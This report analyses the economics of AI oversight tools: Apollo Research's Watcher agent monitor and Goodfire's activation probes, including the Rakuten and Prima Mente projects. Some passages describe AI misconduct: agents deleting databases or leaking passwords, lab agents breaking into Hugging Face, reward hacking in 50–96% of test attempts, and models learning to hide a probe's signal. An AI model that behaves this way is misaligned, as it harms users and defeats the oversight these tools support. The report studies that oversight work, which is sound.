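| Agent use triples | $63.00 | $3 | −$26.00 | −65% |
| Both | $31.50 | $3 | $5.50 | 14% |

At a fixed subscription price, the firm keeps its margin only if token prices fall as fast as agent use grows. It must also be able to keep using a model that has become cheaper. If only the newest models can judge what more capable agents are doing, the firm may pay as much per token as before. Apollo hasn't needed the newest model so far. Watcher's default strong model was Claude Opus 4.7, although Apollo used the newer Opus 4.8 to help label its test data.

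Monitoring costs can grow faster than the number of actions in a session, because a monitor that reads the whole session before every decision rereads the earlier steps each time. If each action adds 1,000 tokens, the monitor reads about 5 million tokens over 100 actions and about 20 million over 200. Apollo found that showing the monitor more of the session almost always improved its decisions. As a compromise, it suggests leaving out tool results, which make up most of the text.

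Based on 7,500 tool calls from its own coding sessions, Apollo estimates that Watcher adds 3–5% to the cost of running agents, and that the Lite version adds 1–3%. For a developer who spends $500 a month on agents, the standard version would add $15–25, so the invented figure of $21 is realistic.

A firm can protect itself by charging in proportion to use. If tokens cost it 4% of the customer's agent spending and it charges 8%, it keeps half of its revenue after the token bill, however much the agents are used. But the customer can no longer predict its bill. Self-hosting also moves the risk to the customer, who pays for the tokens directly. In the example, the firm could then charge $19 for the licence and earn the same $16 of gross profit, which would raise its margin to 84%. If agent use tripled, the customer would pay the extra $42 for tokens.

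By contrast, Apollo presumably pays for the tokens in the free version, because its cloud grades those sessions. With the invented costs, a free user as active as a paying one would cost Apollo $24 a month, which is the gross profit from one and a half paying developers.

It isn't clear that customers would pay $40. Agent Approve, a much simpler product, forwards an agent's risky commands to the developer's phone and blocks more than 250 destructive patterns. Agent Approve (2026) announced a price of $14.99 a month, less than the monitor's token bill in the example. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, has compared AI safety to computer security, which he estimates is about 5–10% of the size of the IT market. If companies spent the same proportion of their agent costs on security, the developer with $500 of agent costs would have a security budget of $25–50 a month. Watcher's tokens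 would use up about half of that before Apollo earned anything.

### Laboratories as suppliers and competitors

Watcher can stop an action in Claude Code or Codex because Anthropic and OpenAI have given these agents hooks, which are points where outside software can run. Each agent's hooks work differently, so Apollo Research has to build a separate connection for each agent and update it if the lab changes the hooks. Apollo's *Self-hosting* describes a second route, in which a company sends Copilot's traffic through its own gateway, and the gateway holds each tool call until Watcher decides whether to allow it.

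Apollo also relies on the laboratories for the models inside Watcher. By default, Watcher uses a cheap model from OpenAI and a strong one from Anthropic. Customers can choose other models, and Apollo can connect an enterprise customer's self-hosted models. A price rise by one laboratory would therefore hurt Apollo but not necessarily end the product, though a replacement model might make worse decisions.

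Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex have built-in monitors, called auto mode and auto-review, that decide which of the agent's actions can go ahead without the developer's approval. Apollo calls them good products but gives several reasons to buy its own monitor, Watcher, as well. Watcher applies the same policy to agents from different companies. It lets security staff see every developer's sessions and enforce settings, whereas the built-in monitors leave control with the developer. It can also combine models from different companies, which Apollo considers useful because it finds GPT models too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their own reasoning.

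The most durable reason to pay Apollo is probably that it covers several agents, since Anthropic has little reason to build a good monitor for Codex. A lab could fairly easily add a company-wide dashboard and locked settings if large customers asked for them. A company that uses only Claude Code would then have much less reason to pay Apollo.

The laboratories also monitor the agents their own staff use. OpenAI uses a frontier reasoning model to check about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, roughly 30 minutes after the event, according to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026). Anthropic runs its own layered system, in which people read about thirty summaries a week. The laboratories evidently prefer to build these systems themselves, so they are unlikely to become large customers for Watcher. They can also run monitoring more cheaply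 than Apollo, which buys tokens from them while they use their own models at cost.

*Why Rogue AI Agents Are A Wake-Up Call For Security Teams* (Alspach, 2026) reports that executives at security vendors and resellers think businesses can no longer assume that the laboratories' built-in safeguards will meet their needs. Those executives sell the alternatives, but they have a good argument because the laboratories' agents carried out break-ins that summer.

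Some people doubt that another AI model is the best way to monitor agents. Inc. Russia reports that Simon Willison, a technology blogger, would rather rely on detailed network logs and traditional analysis. Avery Pennarun, the head of Tailscale, said that companies should control agents' network access on the same principles as human users'. An agent that has no password for the customer database can't delete it, and withholding the password uses no tokens. But agents need some access to do useful work, and the company then needs a way to judge how they use it.

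AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* argues that known control methods would have prevented OpenAI's agents from hacking Hugging Face, but that more capable agents will require better ones. It calls for investment in turning existing research into usable tools and for changes that get organisations to adopt them. Apollo makes a similar case for Watcher, but AI as Normal Technology doesn't sell a monitor.

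Watcher also complicates Apollo's work as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that assessors inside a laboratory should have no other significant business with it. Apollo assesses OpenAI, uses its models in Watcher and works with its auto-review team to make the two products fit together. These ties may be too small to count as significant, but they would grow if Watcher succeeded, and Apollo would then have more to lose from a dispute with OpenAI.

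### Why Apollo became a company

Apollo started on grants. Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research* (2023) lists a grant of $1,535,480 for start-up costs, and its *Apollo Research General Support* lists a later grant of $2,178,700. Until January 2026, Apollo operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that lends its legal status to other projects.

Apollo cited scale, as well as growing demand for its work, as a reason for becoming a public benefit corporation. Hobbhahn expected an organisation could usefully spend $10–100 million on computing for automated safety research in 2026 or 2027, and he guessed that venture capitalists would provide such money faster than philanthropists. Even $10 million is more than twice the two grants combined. The venture firm 50Y led Apollo's first investment round. Apollo said investors had offered more than it wanted to take, but it did not say how much it raised.

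Donors had paid for the research the new company would build on, so Apollo could not simply hand it to investors. An outside firm valued the intellectual property, and the company bought it from the non-profit at that price, which Apollo did not publish. Apollo had told its donors from the beginning that it might make such a change.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his forecasts of AI development, is the first director with a mandate to prioritize the mission. The other two directors can outvote him, and directors with that mandate would still be a minority on a board of six. Apollo said in January that it was working on further safeguards.

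Apollo's research and product work are less separate than the announcement suggested. By May, Apollo had a monitoring team with a research group and a product group that pass results to each other, while a different team studied scheming. This sharing makes sense for a monitor, because the researchers learn from real failures and the product gets their improvements. Apollo Research's *About Apollo* lists Hobbhahn under both "Leadership" and "Monitoring & Product". Apollo's researchers now have to compete with Watcher for his attention, although a chief executive can reasonably spend time on a new product.

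### Hobbhahn's conditions for a safety product

Hobbhahn explained his reasoning in *The case for AGI safety products*, a personal post published alongside the conversion. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that could competently run a safety research project that would take a human expert six months or more. He wants a product to meet five conditions:

1. It speeds up safety work in particular, for example by giving the laboratories' safety teams better tools.
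2. There is a clear reason to think it will still help when AI reaches that level.
3. It makes the use of today's most advanced agents safer.
4. Improving it for customers also improves safety at the frontier.
5. It makes a profit.

Watcher does best on the third. It can stop an agent from deleting a database or publishing a password, and the test results suggest that it usually will. A count of the accidents Watcher has prevented for customers would be better evidence, but Apollo has not published one.

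Apollo's monitoring research does more to meet the first condition than its product, Watcher. The laboratories can use Apollo's published work on building monitors, and its findings from attacking the laboratories' own monitors, even if nobody buys Watcher. Sales would help mainly by funding the research and supplying examples of real failures.

Hobbhahn says that almost everything depends on the second condition. He expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current systems, and he thinks agents will go on acting through readable commands and code even if people can no longer follow their reasoning. If so, a monitor that judges actions should remain useful. He accepts that this argument should not convince someone who thinks safety mainly needs a theoretical breakthrough. Apollo designed Watcher with future agents in mind. Its scores reflect both the direct damage an action does and whether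 the action suggests that the agent has stopped following the user's intentions. Apollo says that most failures today are of the direct kind but expects this to change as agents work for longer on their own.

Watcher is most likely to fail the fourth condition. Security teams want to prevent leaks, deletions and outages. At the launch, Apollo began its list of problems with agents "strategically lying to their users". The default security monitor for whole sessions now scores nine kinds of harm, including exposed passwords, insecure code and disrupted infrastructure, but deception isn't one of them. The action monitor still looks for attempts to undermine oversight, and customers can add their own monitors, so Apollo hasn't necessarily given up on deception. But the omission is what one would expect if buyers' priorities were shaping the product. Hobbhahn calls this danger "getting pulled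 sideways", and it includes the drift towards ordinary business customers that he warned of in 2023.

Hobbhahn expected broad demand for monitoring but said in January that nobody had yet verified it in practice. Investors seem to agree with him. The accelerator Y Combinator has funded 106 companies that make tools for observing AI systems, according to Cadena 3's *¿La solución para agentes de IA rebeldes?*. With so many startups, there is a lot of competition for the same customers. Apollo acknowledges that security buyers struggle to put a value on preventing a bad action, and it is working on ways to estimate that value.

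One reader of Hobbhahn's post argued that founders should build whatever customers want and return to safety later, with more money and a larger team, because successful startups often change direction before they find something that sells. This might well produce a healthier company than insisting on all five conditions from the start. But Hobbhahn had warned in the same post that people can nearly always find an argument that a profitable detour will help safety in the long run, and he worried about believing such arguments himself.

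## Monitoring from inside the model

Most of the cost of running a monitor like Watcher comes from running a second model to read what the first has done. A probe avoids most of this cost by reusing activations the monitored model has already computed. Goodfire has built probes for Rakuten, a Japanese internet company. Since October 2026, Goodfire has also offered monitors for the open-weight model Kimi K3 through Baseten, which hosts such models for other businesses.

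### How a probe becomes a product

*Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the standard way to fit a probe, logistic regression on the activations *h* that labelled sessions produce at one layer of the model. The probe converts a weighted sum of these activations into a score between 0 and 1, *p* = σ(*w·h + b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

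To turn the fitted probe into a product, a firm runs it on other harmless sessions and sets the threshold so that only an acceptable share of them score above it. The customer's server then computes *p* for each token as the model generates it. Any session that crosses the threshold goes to a more expensive check, such as a language model that reads the text.

A single token is poor evidence of harm, since the word "bomb" also appears in history essays. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) therefore uses a running average of token scores, *s* = α*p* + (1 − α) × (previous *s*), where *p* is the current token's score. With α = 0.1, one token that scores 1 after a run of zeros raises the average only to 0.1, while ten in a row raise it to 0.65.

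Few companies have many recorded attacks, so a firm may have a language model write the training examples. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes this way to recognise conversations that could lead to serious harm, and the probes also worked on real data. The forum post of the same name lists some of the probes' mistakes. One probe rated "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" as high-stakes, and jokes about serious subjects lowered the scores. Scores were also generally too low, but a firm can correct for that by lowering the threshold.

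Recording activations from a very large model takes a lot of engineering. If a layer has 8,000 activations per token and each takes two bytes, the activations from a billion tokens of sessions fill 16 terabytes for that layer alone. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* is about recording activations from a trillion-parameter model, whose size and complicated architecture make it harder to work with than the small models researchers usually study. A hosting company could learn to do this, but a finished probe would save its engineers the work.

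### Why the added computing is small

Running a probe on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B increases the computing by about one part in two million. The model has 8 billion parameters and does roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token, or about 16 billion operations. Each layer passes on 4,096 activations, and a probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each, or about 8,000 operations. This fits the result of McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes performed about as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computing.

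The separate text classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model they guarded. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a probe could match a separate classifier 2% of the main model's size with almost no extra computing. Anthropic's 2026 system combines a probe with a small text classifier. On requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the combination can resist attacks better than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing. Anthropic also found that the mistakes of a probe and a text classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers, so the two work well together.

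### Goodfire's monitors for Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Kimi, Moonshot's product site, so most companies that use it will rent it from a host. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that the model's own safeguards did not stop cyber misuse. A host that wants to prevent such misuse has to add its own protection.

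Press summaries of Goodfire's monitors give two sets of results:

| | First summary | Second summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious sessions caught | About 93% | 94% |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 5.5% | 8.7% |
| Cost of Goodfire's monitor | $185 per million exchanges | $51 for 1,500 sessions |
| Cost of the monitor it is compared with | Roughly $200,000 per million exchanges (premium) | $233 for 1,500 sessions (cheaper) |
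| Resulting saving | About 1,080-fold | About 4.6-fold |

The detection rates could come from one probe at two thresholds, because a lower threshold catches more attacks and also flags more harmless sessions. They could also come from two different sets of test sessions.

The costs are harder to reconcile. The first summary implies about a fiftieth of a cent per exchange and the second 3.4 cents per session, which agree only if a session contains about 184 exchanges. That is possible for an agent that works for hours. Alternatively, the $51 may include having a language model review the flagged sessions. If 15% of the 1,500 sessions were malicious, the probe would flag 322 sessions in total, and reviewing those with the cheaper monitor would cost $50.

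The size of the saving depends mostly on which monitor is used for comparison. A premium monitor at 20 cents an exchange could easily cost more than the exchange itself, so few hosts would buy one. The cheaper monitor is a fairer comparison if it catches about as many attacks. A host saves about 12 cents a session compared with that monitor. That is still worthwhile for a host with millions of sessions, but much less impressive than a thousandfold saving.

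All these figures are running costs. They do not reveal what Baseten or its customers pay Goodfire, or how much revenue the monitors earn.

### When most alarms are false

If a host serves a million sessions and one in 1,000 is malicious, a monitor with the first summary's rates flags 930 of the 1,000 malicious sessions and 54,945 of the 999,000 harmless ones. Fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. That share is much higher where attacks are common.

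| Malicious sessions | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5.5% | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 940 | 86,913 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 10 | 5.5% | 93,000 | 49,500 | 65% |
| 1 in 10 | 8.7% | 94,000 | 78,300 | 55% |

If each flag takes $25 of a person's time to review, the 55,875 flags in the first row cost $1.4 million to review, or about $1,500 for each attack caught. Running the monitor costs only $34,000, even at the second summary's higher price of 3.4 cents a session, so the host should send only some of the flags to a person.

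A language model can check the flags first. Suppose it costs 15.5 cents a session, like the cheaper monitor above, catches 95% of malicious sessions and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Suppose also that its mistakes have nothing to do with the probe's. For a million sessions with one in 1,000 malicious, the host's options are:

| Design | Monitoring cost | Flags for staff | Review cost | Total cost | Attacks caught |
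| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Probe only | $34,000 | 55,875 | $1,397,000 | $1,431,000 | 930 |
| Language model only | $155,000 | 20,930 | $523,000 | $679,000 | 950 |
| Probe, then language model | $43,000 | 1,982 | $50,000 | $92,000 | 884 |

The combination costs about a seventh as much as the language model alone, mostly because staff have far fewer sessions to read, but it misses 66 more attacks. If the two monitors tend to make the same mistakes, so that the language model wrongly flags 10% of the harmless sessions it receives, the total cost rises to about $202,000, which is still much less than the cost of either monitor alone.

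NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes a system of this kind that OpenAI built for its own models. The probes catch as much as possible but raise some false alarms, and a language model reviews what they flag. OpenAI also reviews a random 5% of the activity that the probes let through to estimate how much they miss. For example, three bad sessions in that sample would imply about 60 in all the activity let through. Internal coding traffic and the largest reinforcement learning runs skip the probes and go straight to the language model. NDTV Profit attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes, which suggests that OpenAI doesn't trust them as a first filter where it is most worried.

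A lower false-alarm rate would be worth more to a host than cheaper computing. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Anthropic set its system's thresholds to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. At that rate, a monitor that still caught 93% of attacks would raise only 999 false alarms per million sessions, and almost half of its flags would be right. Goodfire couldn't achieve both rates just by raising its monitor's threshold, because the monitor would then miss more attacks.

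Anthropic's figure is also for an easier problem, since few people have innocent reasons to ask about making nerve gas. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of recent papers, compares Anthropic's system with Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattacks and describes the cyber problem as harder. Security staff look for software weaknesses as part of their jobs, and their requests can look much like an attacker's. Known attacks got past every method DeepMind tested more than 1% of the time.

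A host's false-alarm rate may also differ from the rate measured in a test. If Goodfire chose harmless test sessions that looked suspicious, ordinary customers will set off fewer alarms. A host can measure its own rate by running the monitor silently on its traffic before letting it block anything.

Some hosts can't review sessions afterwards. Baseten announced in November 2026 that it would offer Kimi K3 and other open-weight models through Microsoft Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, without storing prompts or responses. Under those terms, a monitor has to act during the session. At the 5.5% false-positive rate, blocking every flagged session would interrupt about one in 18 harmless sessions, and customers would presumably leave.

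### Personal data at Rakuten

The best-documented sale of probes to a deployer is Goodfire's work for Rakuten, which has more than 44 million monthly users in Japan. Rakuten wanted to remove names, addresses, phone numbers and emails from messages to its AI agents before the messages reached outside model providers. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that the detector had to be cheap enough to run on every message, work in English and Japanese, and miss as little personal data as possible. Goodfire had to train it on artificial messages because real ones contained the data Rakuten wanted to protect.

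Goodfire ran each message through a copy of Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model, a setup it calls a sidecar. It recorded the 4,096 activations at layer 12 and passed them through a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that turns them into 32,768 features, only a few of which are active at a time. Each feature tends to correspond to a recognisable concept. Goodfire trained a classifier on these features to decide whether each token was part of a name, an address, a phone number, an email or none of these.

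The classifier scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of personal data found with the share of flags that are correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when Goodfire prompted it to find the personal data. On real messages, the probes trained on features found more of the personal data than probes trained on raw activations. Rakuten deployed the feature-based probes.

Goodfire compared the probe's cost with that of two language models that performed about as well. The probe was 10 times cheaper than GPT-5 Mini and 500 times cheaper than Claude Opus 4.1, so here too the saving depends heavily on the comparison. (*How Rakuten secures reliable AI experiences for 44M+ monthly users*, a Goodfire customer story written for prospective buyers, gives a range of 15 to 500 times.) Rakuten has to pay to run the sidecar because its activations, unlike those of a monitored model, don't already exist.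 The saving therefore comes from using a small model instead of a large one.

Goodfire also tested an ordinary text classifier, a much smaller model trained for the task. The classifier matched the probes when the detector had to mark the exact boundaries of each piece of personal data, and beat them when marking half of each piece was enough. Goodfire admits that for some purposes a customer should choose such a classifier. It argues for probes because one sidecar can support many of them. If Rakuten later wanted to detect bank details or medical information, it could add another probe for almost nothing, without affecting the first.

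That is a good argument for a company with dozens of rules to enforce, but Goodfire has to compete with free software. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models that read a customer's written policy and judge text by it. The customer can add a rule by editing the policy, without training anything. These models are slower and use more compute than a probe, so Goodfire's advantage is greatest for customers with a lot of traffic and little time to check each message.

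It is also unclear how often the sparse autoencoder is worth having. According to the notes for an interview with Goodfire staff on the technical podcast Latent Space, sparse autoencoder features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucination, harmful intent and even personal data. Goodfire itself found that raw activations did better when the training data was only in English. A competitor could therefore offer many customers a plain probe on raw activations, which is much easier to build.

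The Rakuten project shows that a large deployer with no plans to train a frontier model had a use for interpretability. It's unclear whether the work was profitable, since neither Goodfire nor Rakuten has said what Rakuten paid. The two companies had worked together since 2024, and technical staff from both developed the detector. If the detector took a team of researchers a year, Goodfire may have lost money on it, unless it can sell much the same detector to other companies.

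### Detecting cheating

In a September 2026 study of reward hacking, Goodfire looked for behaviour that a text monitor may miss. It ran three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common tests of agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and test. Goodfire defined reward hacking broadly, including cases where a model copied a solution from memory when told to solve the problem itself, or reasoned about hidden tests. The rates do not measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work.

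To find the internal signal, Goodfire wrote simple code examples, some with cheating and some without, averaged the model's activations for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction in activation space, and a model's activations point further along it when the model is cheating. Goodfire then searched internet text for the passages that activated the signal most strongly. One was about chips designed to do well on speed tests rather than in normal use, and another was about an image-processing AI that hid information in its pictures to cheat. Neither resembles the code examples, which is evidence that the signal represents cheating in general. The resulting probes also caught cases that language models missed when they read the agent's written reasoning.

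Independent researchers have raised doubts about probes of this kind. *Rogue AI Agents* asks whether probes partly pick up evidence already in the text, and leaves open whether they catch failures that existing monitors miss. Goodfire's result is some evidence that they do, but Goodfire sells probes. *Probing is not enough* objects that researchers often show a probe can tell two groups of examples apart without checking whether the signal influences what the model does. It cites a study of whether models know they are being tested, in which a probe ranked a positive example above a negative one about 83% of the time, but changing the signal reproduced less than 5% of the behaviour. A monitor can be useful without detecting a cause, but a probe that only picks up something that usually accompanies cheating may fail when the model cheats in a new way.

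Probes are well suited to detecting reward hacking because it is so common in training. A probe with the Kimi monitor's error rates would catch 93% of cheating attempts and wrongly flag 5.5% of the others. If half of a million attempts involved cheating, it would raise 465,000 correct flags and 27,500 false ones, so about 94% of its flags would be correct. Developers could use the flags to decide when to pause a training run or repair a task that rewards cheating. The customers would be organisations that train models with reinforcement learning, which are fewer than those that run agents.

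In November, Goodfire used a probe's score as part of the training reward. Booth's *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* describes an experiment in which models had to solve maths puzzles without opening a file that contained the answers. Ordinary training taught them to open it almost every time, so Goodfire used a probe to penalise the cheating. It has tested this only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems. The method may also make the probe unreliable, because a model can learn to hide the signal instead of giving up the behaviour. *Rogue AI Agents* raises a similar worry about monitors used to decide whether a developer may release a model. A customer that trained a model against one probe would need a second probe, not used in training, to check the result.

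### Who can use a probe

A company that rents a closed model can't attach a probe to it. It can instead probe a sidecar, a separate model that reads the same text. But the sidecar's activations don't show what the closed model is computing, and an ordinary classifier could read that text too. A lab could run another firm's probe on its own servers and give customers the score, but it would have to trust that firm with details of its model and would be helping a competitor to its own monitors.

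Frontier laboratories have the best access to model internals but the least need to buy monitors. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have all built probes themselves. They may still pay for outside expertise, as OpenAI is doing with Goodfire, but that contract is for research rather than a finished monitor.

That leaves companies that host open-weight models and companies that run their own. Their share of the market is growing from a low base. Blackbird's *Baseten* puts open and custom models at 5% of companies' total spending on models, but at 30–50% among the most advanced makers of AI applications. Blackbird expects the rest of the market to follow, though it has a reason to be optimistic because it is an investor in Baseten. Open-weight models have also become much better. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that Kimi K3's successor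 scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index of model ability. Baseten is valued at $13 billion, and Microsoft now bills customers for Baseten's models through their existing Azure accounts, which makes it easier for large companies to try them.

Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI models, and 0.5% of what they spend on open and custom models goes to probes. If open and custom models account for 5% of model spending, as Blackbird puts it, all sellers of probes together would earn $25 million a year. If that share rose to 30%, they would earn $150 million, which is still modest for a market that several venture-backed firms might have to divide.

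A seller also has to keep up with new models, since a probe fitted to one model doesn't carry over to an unrelated one. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, about three months after Kimi K3 and in the same month that Goodfire offered its monitors. K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, so the probes might still work, but Goodfire would have to test them and perhaps fit them again. A seller has the same problem when a customer trains its own version of an open-weight model.

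This upkeep gives customers a reason to subscribe instead of buying a probe once, and it costs about the same however many subscribe. Suppose a firm needs four researchers at $300,000 a year each to maintain monitors for the leading open-weight models. It would break even on that work with six hosts paying $200,000 a year each. Nearly all the revenue from any further host would be gross profit, because hosts run the monitors on their own servers. With only six customers, though, the firm would lose money on the work if one left, much like a firm with three laboratory contracts.

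Moonshot also has some say over the market for Kimi monitors. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* explains that certain companies that sell access to Kimi K3 need a separate agreement with Moonshot, while companies that use it only internally don't. If Moonshot refused to renew such an agreement, the host could no longer offer the model, and the firm that supplied its monitors would lose the sale. Attackers can also avoid the monitors by going to a host that doesn't use them or, with enough computers, by downloading the model and running it without one.

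## Interpreting specialised models in science and medicine

A specialised model can detect a disease from a blood sample or predict the effect of a mutation even when its makers don't know which patterns in the data it relies on. An interpretability firm offers to find those patterns by looking for the internal features behind the predictions and expressing them as something a scientist can measure, such as the length of a DNA fragment. The customer can then test the pattern as a hypothesis if it is new to science, or correct the model if the pattern is an accident of the data.

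A model trained on X-rays from two hospitals might learn to recognise the hospital with the sicker patients instead of the disease, and then fail at a third hospital. Booth reports that in early tests, Goodfire's method of using probes in training could make medical-image models rely less on misleading clues.

Goodfire's *Life Sciences* sales page, which lists no prices, advertises services for checking what a model has learned, searching the model for discoveries and building custom models. The page is aimed at organisations that train or fine-tune their own models.

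### Prima Mente's Alzheimer's model

Prima Mente, founded in 2022, has a little over two dozen employees, according to the biotechnology magazine GEN. Its *Pleiades* models, the largest of which has 7 billion parameters, were trained on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA. Each token represents a DNA letter or a methyl group, which is a kind of epigenetic mark. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* describes the training data as proprietary, so a competitor could not easily build the same model.

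Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood, and some of these come from the brain. To detect Alzheimer's disease, Prima Mente ran each person's fragments through Pleiades and trained a second network to combine the results, first for each region of the genome and then for the whole person. The company used more than 30 billion fragments from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had an Alzheimer's diagnosis, and the two groups were similar in age and sex.

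The classifier did about as well as leading protein tests, but Prima Mente couldn't tell which signals it used. Goodfire's *How we identified a novel class of biomarkers for Alzheimer’s detection* explains that the company had thousands of possible biomarkers and had to decide which ones deserved time in its wet lab. Goodfire's researchers joined Prima Mente's team after it had finished training the model. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, sets out what they did:

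1. They trained probes on the last layer of Pleiades to see what information it contained. The probes could read a fragment's length and methylation accurately, but its position in the genome less well.
2. Because a probe can find information that the model never uses, they also trained a sparse autoencoder on the same layer and estimated how strongly each of its features affected the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine closely followed fragment length.
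3. They plotted how the model represents different lengths and found a smooth U-shaped curve. Its shape was distinctive at certain lengths, including 147 and 167 base pairs. DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and these are the lengths of one winding without and with the strand that links it to the next.
4. They built a much simpler classifier. Seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 genome regions gave 2,478 candidates. The researchers repeated the selection on 100 random resamples of the training group and kept the 11 measures that they picked at least 90% of the time.

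The proposed biomarkers are patterns of fragment length in particular regions, especially the share of unusually short fragments. Cancer researchers already use such patterns. *Computational Methods and Challenges in Cell-Free DNA Analysis for Multi-Cancer Early Detection* (2026) lists several cancer detectors that include fragment size. Goodfire says nobody had systematically applied these patterns to Alzheimer's before.

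Goodfire tested the simple classifiers on 25 people from a separate cohort called OPTIMA. It scored each classifier by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. If the 25 people had been 12 patients and 13 healthy volunteers, there would be 156 patient-volunteer pairs, and a score of 0.78 would mean ranking about 122 of them correctly.

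| Measures used | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell types the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All of these | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

OPTIMA differed from the training group in age and in how doctors made the diagnosis, so it tested whether the signal carries over to a different group. But with only 25 people, the interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and it overlaps considerably with the interval for methylation.

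The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease. Goodfire interprets this as evidence that the signal is specific to Alzheimer's, which would help tell the diseases apart. But a classifier that failed on new data would give the same result, so this test is weak evidence of specificity until the Alzheimer's result is confirmed in a larger group.

Goodfire also warns that differences in fragment length might come from how researchers collected the data rather than from the disease. For example, the fragments might have changed if patients' blood waited longer for processing than healthy volunteers' blood. Interpretability cannot settle this, because it only identifies what the model uses. Goodfire still called the biomarkers the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that others can adapt to many tasks).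 The biomarkers are a promising hypothesis, but calling them a "major finding" is premature after a test on 25 people.

### From a biomarker to a test

Prima Mente would have to repeat the result in a much larger and more varied population before anyone could sell a diagnostic test based on fragment length. It would also have to compare the test with brain scans or spinal fluid tests and show that different clinics get the same answer from the same blood. Goodfire said in January that validation in larger cohorts was under way. GEN reported that Prima Mente was also using Pleiades in SANDBOX, a clinical study at 15 British sites.

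Another study, Bio-Hermes-002, compares blood and digital tests with brain scans. It is enrolling 1,000 people at 25 sites in three countries, according to LifeArc and Global Alzheimer's Platform Foundation's *Scientists test whether a finger prick blood test could be used* (2026). It is due to finish in 2028.

A fragment-length test would also enter a crowded market. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared its first blood test for Alzheimer's in May 2025, and Rutgers Brain Health Institute's *FDA Clears Fourth New Blood Test to Diagnose Alzheimer’s* (2026) reported four by September 2026. The first, from Fujirebio, agreed with brain scans and spinal fluid tests about 92% of the time, according to PhillyVoice's *New finger-prick blood test could help in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease* (2026). That percentage isn't comparable with an AUROC, but doctors already have a good test and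 would need a reason to order another.

One reason might be that the two work better together. GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with 89% success, which rose to 97% when Prima Mente added protein markers such as pTau-217, a form of the tau protein that several of the cleared tests measure. GEN doesn't give a result for the protein markers alone, so they could account for most of the 97%. Both figures are also for the full model, and nobody has shown that the 11-measure classifier would add as much.

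The Alzheimer's claim has since become less prominent in Prima Mente's technical papers. The abstract of the first Pleiades paper reported high accuracy on Alzheimer's and Parkinson's patients, but the abstract of a later one, *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, mentions neither disease. The omission isn't evidence that the result failed, because the later paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference where readers may care more about the model than its medical use.

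Goodfire presents its project with Prima Mente as a customer story and says it provided its Ember platform. That makes Prima Mente the most likely paying customer among Goodfire's scientific partners, but neither company has announced a payment. Prima Mente's budget is probably modest. The Alzheimer's Disease Data Initiative named it one of two winners of a competition that began with a $1 million prize, and a sum of that size would matter to a company with two dozen staff.

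### Genomes, genetic variants and materials

Corona's *AI model trained on 100,000+ species learns to read* reports that the Arc Institute's Evo 2 model was trained on DNA from more than 100,000 species. *Interpreting Evo 2* describes how Goodfire's researchers trained sparse autoencoders on layer 26 of the model and found that many of the features matched known biology. They also found that the model's activations reflect the tree of life, with species arranged by how closely they are related. The work became part of the Evo 2 paper in *Nature*.

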